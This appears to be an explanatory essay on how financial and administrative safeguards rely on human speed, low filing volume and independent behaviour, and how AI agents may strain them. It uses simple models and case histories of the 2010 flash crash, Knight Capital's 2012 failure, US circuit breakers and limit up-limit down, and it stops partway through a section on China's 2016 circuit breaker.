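# Human-speed institutions and machine-speed AI agents

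## What safeguards assume about speed, volume and independence

Many of the procedures that courts, stock exchanges, banks and regulators use to limit harm work only because people take time to act, put off paperwork and seldom all do the same thing at once. AI agents, which trade, pay or file documents on someone's behalf, can act in seconds and do paperwork at almost no cost, and thousands of them may run on the same few models.

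The US process for handling large bank failures, for example, relies on the weekend. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits. The FDIC immediately moved all insured deposits into a new bank, and customers could draw on them from Monday morning (Seward & Kissel, 2023). The FDIC (2025) has since refocused its planning for large failures on selling the bank over a weekend. Hill, then the agency's acting chairman, said that if no buyer turned up in time, the FDIC would run the bank briefly while still seeking one. In its handbook on failed banks, the FDIC calls speed "critical" for a very large institution because the damage can reach the national economy. But speed in this setting means two days of work while the bank is closed, and the plan works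 only if the bank lasts until Friday.

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as a court or a deposit insurer. A safeguard is a rule, procedure or body meant to prevent, stop or repair harm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent makes the plan and enters into the transactions itself.

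Institutional mismatch occurs when a practice that used to work fails because a condition it relied on no longer holds. A bank that collapses because its managers made bad loans is not a case of mismatch, and neither is a safeguard that never worked. Establishing a mismatch requires naming the condition and showing that the safeguard needed it and that it no longer holds. Nobody need have written the condition down, since practices that survive tend to suit the conditions around them.

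Much of the argument about AI agents depends on three such conditions: that trouble develops slowly enough for people to respond, that using a procedure takes effort, and that people do not all act alike. The models below are highly simplified, but they use basic arithmetic to show where safeguards that rely on these conditions fail, which is not always where one would expect.

### Delay

Every correction is delayed because someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and by then the problem may have grown or shrunk. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives two everyday examples of delay, the body adjusting its blood pressure after a person stands up quickly and a room warming some time after someone turns up the thermostat. The paper then works through a technical example in which a controller keeps a simple system stable. When the part that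 carries out the controller's commands lags a little more, the system becomes unstable even though the control rule is the same, and the controller amplifies the swings it was supposed to damp.

For institutions the relevant disturbance is one that feeds on itself, such as a fall in price that prompts more selling. Let x be its size. Then:

dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t−T)

The left side is the rate at which the disturbance changes. On the right, g is its growth rate when nobody intervenes, k is the strength of the correction, and T is the delay, so that the corrector responds now to the size the disturbance had a time T ago. With no delay, any k greater than g will bring x back to zero. With a delay this is no longer enough. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that k must exceed g and that T must also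 be shorter than

arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²)

This limit comes closest to 1/g when the correction only just outweighs the growth, and it shrinks towards zero as the correction gets stronger. So once g·T reaches 1, no value of k stabilises the system.

Take a disturbance that doubles every minute. Its growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 per minute, so 1/g is about 1.44 minutes, or 87 seconds. A corrector later than that cannot steady it at any strength. Stronger corrections have less time still:

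| Correction strength k | Longest delay the system tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times g | 81 seconds |
| 2 times g | 52 seconds |
| 10 times g | 13 seconds |

Correcting more strongly to make up for a delay, though natural, makes things worse in this model. Because a strong correction responds to old information, it keeps pushing after the disturbance has shrunk and drives the system past its resting point.

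The time limit for responding is always 1.44 times the doubling time. A problem that doubles once a day leaves about 35 hours, enough for a committee to meet, while one that doubles every second leaves about a second and a half. The second case is an example of machine speed, which means action faster than a person can notice, understand and respond to. In practice, machine speed ranges from microseconds in trading to minutes in banking.

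The equation also ignores that real disturbances run out. A bank has only so many deposits to lose, so the more practical quantity is the response window, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where stopping it no longer helps. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawals become visible at 0.1% of deposits and fatal at 25%. Withdrawals must double about eight times to go from 0.1% to 25%, so the window is about eight days if they double daily and eight minutes if they double every minute. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

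The equation leaves out some ways to escape the trap. One is to act on a forecast of where the system will be when the correction takes effect, which can offset the delay. Most of the paper by Kunisch and Rodrigues concerns a controller that does this. But the forecast needs a good model of the disturbance, and any error in the starting estimate grows as fast as the disturbance does. If an official looks ten doublings ahead with an error of 1%, the correction leaves a problem ten times the size of the original. Another way is to decide the response beforehand and trigger it automatically, which brings T close to zero. US exchanges extended rules of this kind after the crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. A third is to stop the disturbance from growing, which is mainly how the FDIC's weekend works. Closing the bank brings g close to zero, so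 the officials' slowness hardly matters.

### Volume

Few offices that take complaints, appeals or applications could cope if everyone entitled to use them did so. Most people never do, because using a procedure takes time, money and skill. A tedious form therefore helps keep an office's workload manageable, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a day. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time between a case arriving and the office deciding it is

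1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 90 arrivals a day, the average wait is a tenth of a day, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 99 arrivals, it is a full day, so ten per cent more cases make the average wait ten times as long. With 120 arrivals, the formula no longer applies because there is no stable average, and the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 5,000 cases, and a person who files then waits ten weeks for a decision.

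A small change in behaviour is enough to raise filings from 90 to 120 a day. If 10,000 people each day have some ground for a claim, 90 filings means that nine in every thousand file. The office falls permanently behind once twelve in every thousand do, so a tool that drafts and submits the claim for a few pence would only have to get three more people in every thousand to file.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and one at a time, that the time each case takes varies at random around an average, and that the office works through them in order. Bursts of cases make waits longer than it predicts. But offices can also respond in ways the formula leaves out. They can hire, charge fees, sort cases by urgency or reject incomplete ones, and long waits deter some people from filing. Offices can also use AI themselves. An office that raised its capacity from 100 to 130 cases a day could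 take 120 a day and still decide them in the original 48 minutes. The effect on waits therefore depends on whether the effort of filing falls faster than the effort of deciding, and there is no general reason why it must.

Someone who has spent a day on a complaint probably cares about it, and an office that receives complaints written in seconds loses that clue. But the effort of filing also keeps out people with good claims and little time. When they finally file, the longer queue is partly a sign that the office has begun to do its job. A related problem could arise in markets that match people with one another, such as hiring, where agents make searching easier. Hadfield and Koh ask whether the congestion from everyone searching at once could cancel that gain, but they leave the question open.

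### Independence

A bank can lend out most of its deposits because on an ordinary day the money customers pay in roughly offsets the money they withdraw. Prices in a deep market stay fairly steady for much the same reason. This works less well when people act alike, and even a small increase in how alike they act can have a large effect.

Take 10,000 actors. Each moves some amount up or down, with a typical size (a standard deviation) of 1 unit. For n actors whose moves have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the spread of the total is

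√( n · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) )

If the actors are independent, ρ is zero and the spread is √10,000, or 100 units. If ρ is 0.1, the spread is about 3,164 units. That correlation is so weak that one actor's moves would explain only 1% of the variation in another's, and an observer comparing actors in pairs could easily conclude that they had nothing in common. Even if ρ is 0.01, the spread is about 1,005 units, ten times what it would be if the actors were independent.

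A bank with 10,000 customers might hold a cash buffer of 300 units against net withdrawals. If its customers act independently and the daily totals follow a bell curve, withdrawals exceed the buffer on about one day in 740. At a correlation of 0.1 between customers, they exceed it on nearly half of all days. Adding correlated customers would not help much. Doubling them to 20,000 would also double the spread of the totals, whereas with independent customers the spread would rise only from 100 to 141, making the bank safer relative to its size.

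Errors can also fail to cancel because they share a bias. Hadfield and Koh consider shoppers who leave their purchases to AI agents that sometimes misjudge what the shoppers want. They argue that market prices can absorb these mistakes if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The zero average matters as much as independence. If each of the 10,000 actors errs by an average of 0.1 units in the same direction, the total shifts by 1,000 units, ten times the ordinary spread, even if their errors are uncorrelated. A model with a slight preference for one marketplace would have this effect.

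Correlated behaviour is the usual term for many actors doing the same thing at once because they share models, data or triggers. EconoTimes reports that Barr's speech also raised concern about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. We cannot use the formula to judge whether he is right to worry. It treats ρ as one fixed number, when in practice people who behave differently in calm weeks may all sell in a bad one, and it leaves out the chance that one actor's sale causes the next. Human beings were never fully independent, and bank runs are far older than software, so the concern is a rise in ρ above its human level. A shared model does not guarantee such a rise, since two agents with the same model but different instructions can take opposite sides of a trade.

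Speed, volume and independence also affect one another. Agents that act alike will file in bursts, and they will speed up a price fall or a run on deposits, leaving less time to respond.

Trading algorithms raised some of these issues before AI agents in the present sense existed. Victor Galaz and Jon Pierre wrote in 2017 that these algorithms had grown from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to as much as 70% of US trading volume. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast*, they described markets that change considerably faster than people can respond, with algorithms able to execute a trade in 0.00000074 seconds. They proposed "increasing transparency, slowing down, and decoupling", and expected all three to be contested. Slowing down relates to delay, and decoupling to independence. Those algorithms, however, mostly belonged to specialist firms.

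### AI agents in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer picks one of three models from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. These can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock or as open-ended as a strategy that runs while the customer sleeps. The agent trades from its own separate account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time. Customers can also choose to approve each trade before it happens, an arrangement called a human in the loop.

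More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and Roberts reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform. That is about 200 a day for each account, so the count may well include more than completed trades. On the company's October earnings call, which appears in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), executives put the assets in agent accounts at over $250 million and those on the whole platform at nearly $400 billion. Even if all these agents had sold everything in the same minute, they would have moved only about six cents of every $100 that Robinhood's customers hold. The share is growing, however, and according to 金融界 the company also plans to offer share trading 24 hours a day, seven days a week, before the end of the year.

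In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous AI in payments, trading and investment could amplify market swings and pressure on liquidity, which is how easily an asset can be sold at once without moving its price. Its Financial Policy Committee focused on the risk of many agents responding to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The warning is sensible, because similar trades add up instead of cancelling out, but it describes a possible future rather than something that has happened.

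Payments have moved more slowly than trading. *Agentic Payments* (2026), from the September report of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes agents that choose the means of payment, the timing and the settlement route, and then pay within a set mandate without asking a person again. The Bundesbank lists herd behaviour among similar agents as a risk, but finds that such payments have only a small market share and that most of the products are at an early stage. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, similarly said that month that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet hand agents control of the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

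Card networks are nevertheless preparing for purchases through agents. Mastercard has formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese internet company Tencent to widen access to such purchases (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Some agents already pay for digital services in cryptocurrency, making payments so small and frequent that card processing would cost too much. How many of these payments happen without human involvement is unclear, and PYMNTS cautions in *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) against using the number of payments to measure truly autonomous commerce.

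For offices that deal with the public, the most relevant development is probably that agents can now use the same channels as people. Hadfield and Koh note that OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could already use a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. An agent that can do this can fill in a form. By November 2026 agents were searching, texting and shopping for people, on an internet whose search engines, browsers and phone lines were still designed for people reading at human speed. Investors have put $515 million into startups building replacements for agents to use, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). Meanwhile, courts and public agencies take many filings and complaints through the old web forms and phone lines.

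## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, was already down more than 300 points when it lost another 600 in about five minutes. Twenty minutes later it had regained most of those 600 points. No news explains the plunge. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that anyone who saw only the day's opening and closing prices would not guess that hundreds of billions of dollars in market value had vanished and come back.

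The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Market makers keep offers to buy and sell open all day and profit from the small gap between the two prices, so they try to resell quickly whatever they buy. Arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap while selling its equivalent where it is more expensive, normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with the shares in the index.

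### The E-mini from 2:32 to 2:45

Prices had been falling since the morning on fears about European government debt. At 2:32 pm New York time a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. These details come from the final report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares.

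Selling in proportion to volume makes sense when high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. The fund's first buyers included high-frequency trading (HFT) firms, which trade automatically, compete on speed and hold positions for seconds or less. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the contract that week, identified 16 HFT accounts. Together these accounts did 29% of the day's trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund's order was over twelve times those two maximums combined.

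So the HFT firms resold what they had bought, largely to one another. Each resale counted as volume, and more volume made the algorithm sell faster. Some arithmetic shows how strong this loop could be. Let B be the volume from everyone else's trading each minute, and suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Total volume then settles at

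B / (1 − 0.09·m)

If every contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, m is 1 and volume is about 1.1 times B. If m is 5, volume is 1.8 times B, and the algorithm sells about two-thirds faster than when m is 1, even though there are no additional buyers. Above m = 11, volume never settles at a stable level. The crash did not require m to be that high, because a seller who speeds up by two-thirds in a thin market can do plenty of damage.

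From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrage traders bought it while selling shares and index funds in New York, which pulled prices there down by a similar amount. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, HFT firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Unfilled buy orders on the exchange had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level.

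Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME's parent company, told the Senate two weeks later that in the last half second of the slide, the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, on the sale of just 1,100 contracts. Nearly half of that drop came within five milliseconds, when the falling price set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price reaches a chosen level.

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange's computers trigger it when executing the next stop-loss orders would move the price more than six points further. During the pause traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts the day. After the E-mini reopened at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed. By 2:55, according to Aldrich and colleagues, it had returned to its level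 before the plunge.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened, so software presumably placed most of the new buy orders. The exchange had well under a second to respond to that final slide, so only a response it had settled on in advance could have come in time.

It is uncertain whether the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that the public feed of share trades had been falling behind since about the start of the crash, so traders were seeing increasingly old prices for the main S&P 500 fund. Once the lag reached 90 seconds, late trades began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The three researchers call this explanation preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

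The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier rate, while the price was mostly rising. Its selling alone therefore cannot explain the fall. The number of people willing to buy changed much more than the amount for sale.

### Single shares

The worst prices of the day came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop automatically when prices moved too far too fast, because such a move may mean that the data are wrong. This is prudent for one firm, but on 6 May these safeguards stopped many firms' systems within the same few minutes, and the orders that would normally have absorbed a burst of selling disappeared.

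Market makers had to quote prices at all times, and many did so with stub quotes, which are offers so far from the market price that nobody expects them to be used, such as an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Brokers who usually filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending those orders to the exchanges instead. Stop-loss orders turned into orders to sell at any price, and for some shares the best remaining offer to buy was at one cent. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

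According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. They did not cancel trades closer to the 2:40 price, such as a sale at a 50% discount.

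By 3:00 most prices were reasonable again. Firms had had time to check their data and systems and switch the systems back on, so this recovery, unlike the one in Chicago, happened at close to human speed.

### The safeguards already in force

The US had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading when a threshold is crossed. Exchanges adopted them in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. By 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow would halt all trading for an hour if it came before 2:00 pm, or for half an hour if it came between 2:00 and 2:30 pm. From 2:30 pm, only a fall of at least 20% would trigger a halt. The fall of 6 May came just after 2:30 pm, but an earlier fall of the same size would not have triggered a halt either, because the Dow's loss peaked at about 9%.

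These gaps were deliberate. The breakers had tripped on only one day, 27 October 1997, when a 7% fall closed the market half an hour early. Regulators and exchanges agreed afterwards that the fall had been too small to justify closing, and in 1998 they raised the thresholds and made it harder to trigger a halt late in the day. The rule was also meant to give people a fair chance to hear about a dramatic decline and respond to it, but on 6 May the decline was over before anyone could have used such a halt.

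CME limited how far its futures could fall in a day, but the first limit was 10%. It had removed a 5% limit in January 2008. The old limit would probably have halted the E-mini's fall on 6 May, though selling might then have moved straight into shares, which had no price limits.

When the price of a share moved too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in that share to let more orders arrive. But many other venues traded the same shares and carried on at full speed, so traders unwilling to wait could send their orders to venues with even fewer buyers. If this happened, it was a clear case of institutional mismatch, because slowing one exchange steadies a share's price only if most of the trading is there. CFTC and SEC staff also heard the opposite view, that the slower trading had gathered buyers and softened the fall, and they did not choose between the two in their preliminary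 report. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, where most exchange-traded funds were listed. The rules allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

### The dispute over causes

In their final report of September 2010, the regulators' staff traced the crash to the fund's order arriving in a nervous market with few buyers, and said that rapid trading among HFT firms made it worse. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the next day that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. It added that the order accounted for under 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

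CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are consistent with the official ones. They are still weaker evidence than they appear. An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume sells less than 9% of current volume whenever volume is rising, so its low share at the height of the panic partly reflects that delay. Total volume is also the wrong comparison, because so much of it was HFT firms trading the same contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, investors selling to lower their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to hold bought. The fund sold about 35,000 before the pause, far more than the 6,000 that intermediaries would hold.

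Even one team's account of how much HFT was to blame has changed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same study, concluded that HFT firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The summary of the published article says only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. These findings can both be true. HFT firms sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, and the price dropped sharply as they did so, but they sold unwanted contracts quickly every day. On the three days before, there was no unusually large seller whose effect on prices they could worsen. The study does not independently support the official account, because the regulators' staff drew on a first draft of it when they wrote their report.

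Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different explanation in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*. They present what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between the E-mini and equivalent funds broke down just before the plunge. In the official account, arbitrage traders kept working and carried the selling from Chicago to New York. If they then stopped, the large seller could sell only to buyers in Chicago. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, at the widest point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for the main S&P 500 fund, a gap that arbitrage would normally close at once. He and Menkveld estimate that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, up to 5.6% of the order. He adds that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

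In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misread supply and demand. On 6 May he had used a modified trading program to keep about $200 million of E-mini sell orders on display, replacing or changing them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

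Sarao was guilty, but the best evidence suggests he did not cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order, timed to the millisecond. They found an unusual build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but these orders, like Sarao's, were well away from the current price. On the other days they examined, similar build-ups had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that it was "highly unlikely" Sarao's orders could have caused the crash and that the fund's order in a shaky market was enough to explain it. They cannot rule out that some trading program read those distant orders and withdrew from the market because of them, since nobody outside the firms knows what their software was doing.

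Their data also count against the idea that overwhelmed computers caused the crash. On 9 August 2011, the busiest day for messages in CME's history, the exchange handled similar or heavier traffic in similarly anxious conditions without a comparable crash.

### How long the explanation took

Five days after the crash, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, insisted that regulators find out immediately what had happened. He called "We don't know" an unacceptable answer, though it was accurate. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, noted that the staff published preliminary findings after twelve days. These were essentially a list of hypotheses. The final report took 147 days, or roughly 47,000 minutes for each minute of the plunge, and did not mention Sarao.

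Much of the delay came from the records. Firms and exchanges stored their trading data in different formats, and staff had to collect and check some of it by hand. The CFTC received a list of completed E-mini trades overnight, but it had to make a special request for the orders that had not led to trades, the ones that matter in a spoofing case. An investigation this slow cannot inform decisions during a crash, and it is little help in deciding what to fix afterwards. By 18 May the SEC expected exchanges to propose circuit breakers for single shares, long before there was an agreed account of the cause. This was reasonable, because a pause can help regardless of what started the fall.

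### Was it exceptional?

Very small, very fast price jumps were common at the time. Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds and found 18,520, or at least a dozen every trading day. They argue that only machines interact in the market during falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds and rises shorter than about 950. To count as extreme, a price had to tick at least ten times in one direction and move by more than 0.8%. That threshold is far smaller than Accenture's fall to a penny, and most investors would never have noticed such a move. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares these jumps across several years and finds that they follow a common pattern and that liquidity plays the dominant role in producing them, which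 is consistent with the nearly empty order book of 6 May.

Larger disturbances became rarer as trading got faster. Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, counted extreme price falls that reversed within the same day. These falls had an average daily frequency of 1.03% from 1993 to 2013 but 0.34% from 2010 to 2013, and the frequency had dropped significantly after the SEC introduced rules to link the exchanges more closely. This result counts against the view that fast, automated markets are simply more fragile than the old ones.

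Averages of this kind treat each share separately, but 6 May was unusual because hundreds of securities broke down within the same 15 minutes. Gao and Mizrach found that breakdowns were more likely in periods when shares suddenly started moving together, and that rises in HFT and in trading of exchange-traded funds tended to precede these periods. So an individual share could become less likely to break down from one year to the next without any fall in the chance of many breaking down at once.

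## Circuit breakers and the other trading rules adopted after 2010

The crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%, led US exchanges to adopt market-wide circuit breakers. Nicholas Brady's presidential task force, which investigated the crash, noted that trading had seized up even without planned halts as the market ran out of buyers. It preferred halts planned in advance to the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", a phrase quoted in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by US exchanges and trading firms.

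The first circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow lost 250 points, then 12% of the index, and for two hours if it lost 400. As the Dow rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points in January 1997, but a fall of that size in October was only 4.5%, and the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. The rule worked only while the index stayed near its 1988 level, a problem that had nothing to do with computers, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages.

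### Today's rules, step by step

After the flash crash the exchanges lowered the triggers, shortened the halts and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. Each morning the computers that consolidate US share data calculate three levels from the index's previous close. If it closed at 5,000, the levels are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. From 9:30 am the computers compare them with the index once a second:

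- At a fall of 7%, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes.
- At 13%, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies at or after 3:25 pm. After a halt, the exchange where a share is listed reopens trading in it with an auction. The Dow fell about 9% on 6 May 2010, so the 7% trigger would probably have stopped trading that day, but only after more than half of the plunge had happened.

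Single shares have a separate rule. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) recounts that exchanges first tried simple breakers, which paused trading in a share during extreme moves. They then replaced these with limit up-limit down (LULD), which aims to prevent trades at extreme prices. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the procedure.

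If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes, that average is the reference price. The bands lie 5% either side of it, at $23.75 and $26.25, and no exchange may execute a trade outside them. For most smaller companies the bands lie 10% either side, and low-priced shares have wider ones.

Now a wave of selling pushes the share's lowest offer price down to $23.75, and the share enters a limit state. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel their offers in that time, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan's website.

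Suppose instead that the price drifts down and the five-minute average reaches $24.60. That is more than 1% from the old reference price, so it becomes the new one, and the bands move to $23.37 and $25.83. An average of $24.80 would not have moved them. Because the bands follow the price, they limit fast falls but not slow ones. In a steady fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier. A share losing 2% a minute is therefore about 5% below its average and hits the band. A share losing 1.5% a minute never hits it, even if the fall lasts an hour and takes away about 60% of the share's value.

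In 2010, a 5% price band around Accenture's last normal price of $39.98 would have prevented any trade below $37.98, including those at one cent. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

In 2025 US shares and funds entered limit states 97,195 times, and 10,763 of these led to pauses. In almost nine out of ten limit states, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds. Most pauses were in smaller companies, and the roughly 1,000 company shares with 5% bands had fewer than one pause a day in total.

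### Knight Capital and controls outside the market

A price band applies regardless of who is trading or why, so the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to limit their own financial exposure. The rule's first serious failure was at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered an old function that kept sending orders without tracking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders over 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, owed about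 $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight's systems kept sending orders while technicians looked for the fault. At one point the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the problem to those as well.

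Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains, the tool was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, a kill switch, which stops a firm's system from acting until someone releases it, would have ended the episode in about 40 seconds if set to trip at $100 million. Market-wide breakers were no substitute, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects largely cancelled out in the index.

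Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case brought under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. Its losses had already hurt it far more than the fine did, and a rival took it over the following year. The case shows that requiring a control is not enough if the control depends on a person reading an email.

An exchange can cancel a bad trade after it happens. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks Knight disrupted, because prices in the others had not moved far enough. This narrow rule seems harsh on the firm that made the mistake, but cancelling trades more freely could discourage traders from buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. A trader who buys during a crash and resells a minute later faces a loss if the exchange then cancels only the purchase.

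Regulators also wanted better records, because investigators had spent months assembling them after the 2010 crash. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade. Firms began reporting to it in June 2020, ten years after the crash. Because they report by the next morning, regulators can use the trail to investigate a crash faster, but not to respond while it is happening. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names and addresses of individual customers, after years of objections about privacy and hacking.

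### The morning of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of limit up-limit down came after a weekend of bad news from China. Between 9:30 and 9:45 am, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below the previous close, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index fell less than 6% and did not trigger a market-wide halt.

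Trading in individual securities paused 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three pauses per product. Nearly half of the shares held by such funds did not begin trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening bell because safeguards there delayed them.

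Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. When many of those shares are not trading, nobody knows exactly what the fund is worth, and a trader who buys it cannot sell the shares to cover the risk. Pausing trading in a share to find a fair price for it can therefore push the fund's price away from the value of its holdings. The bands treat each security as if its price were independent of the others, which is a version of the independence assumption.

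This explanation is incomplete, because a popular fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also swung violently even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Exchanges later agreed on a standard way to reopen a security after a pause. A commentator in Markets Media expected this change to reduce repeat pauses.

### China in January 2016, the United States in March 2020

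At the start of 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

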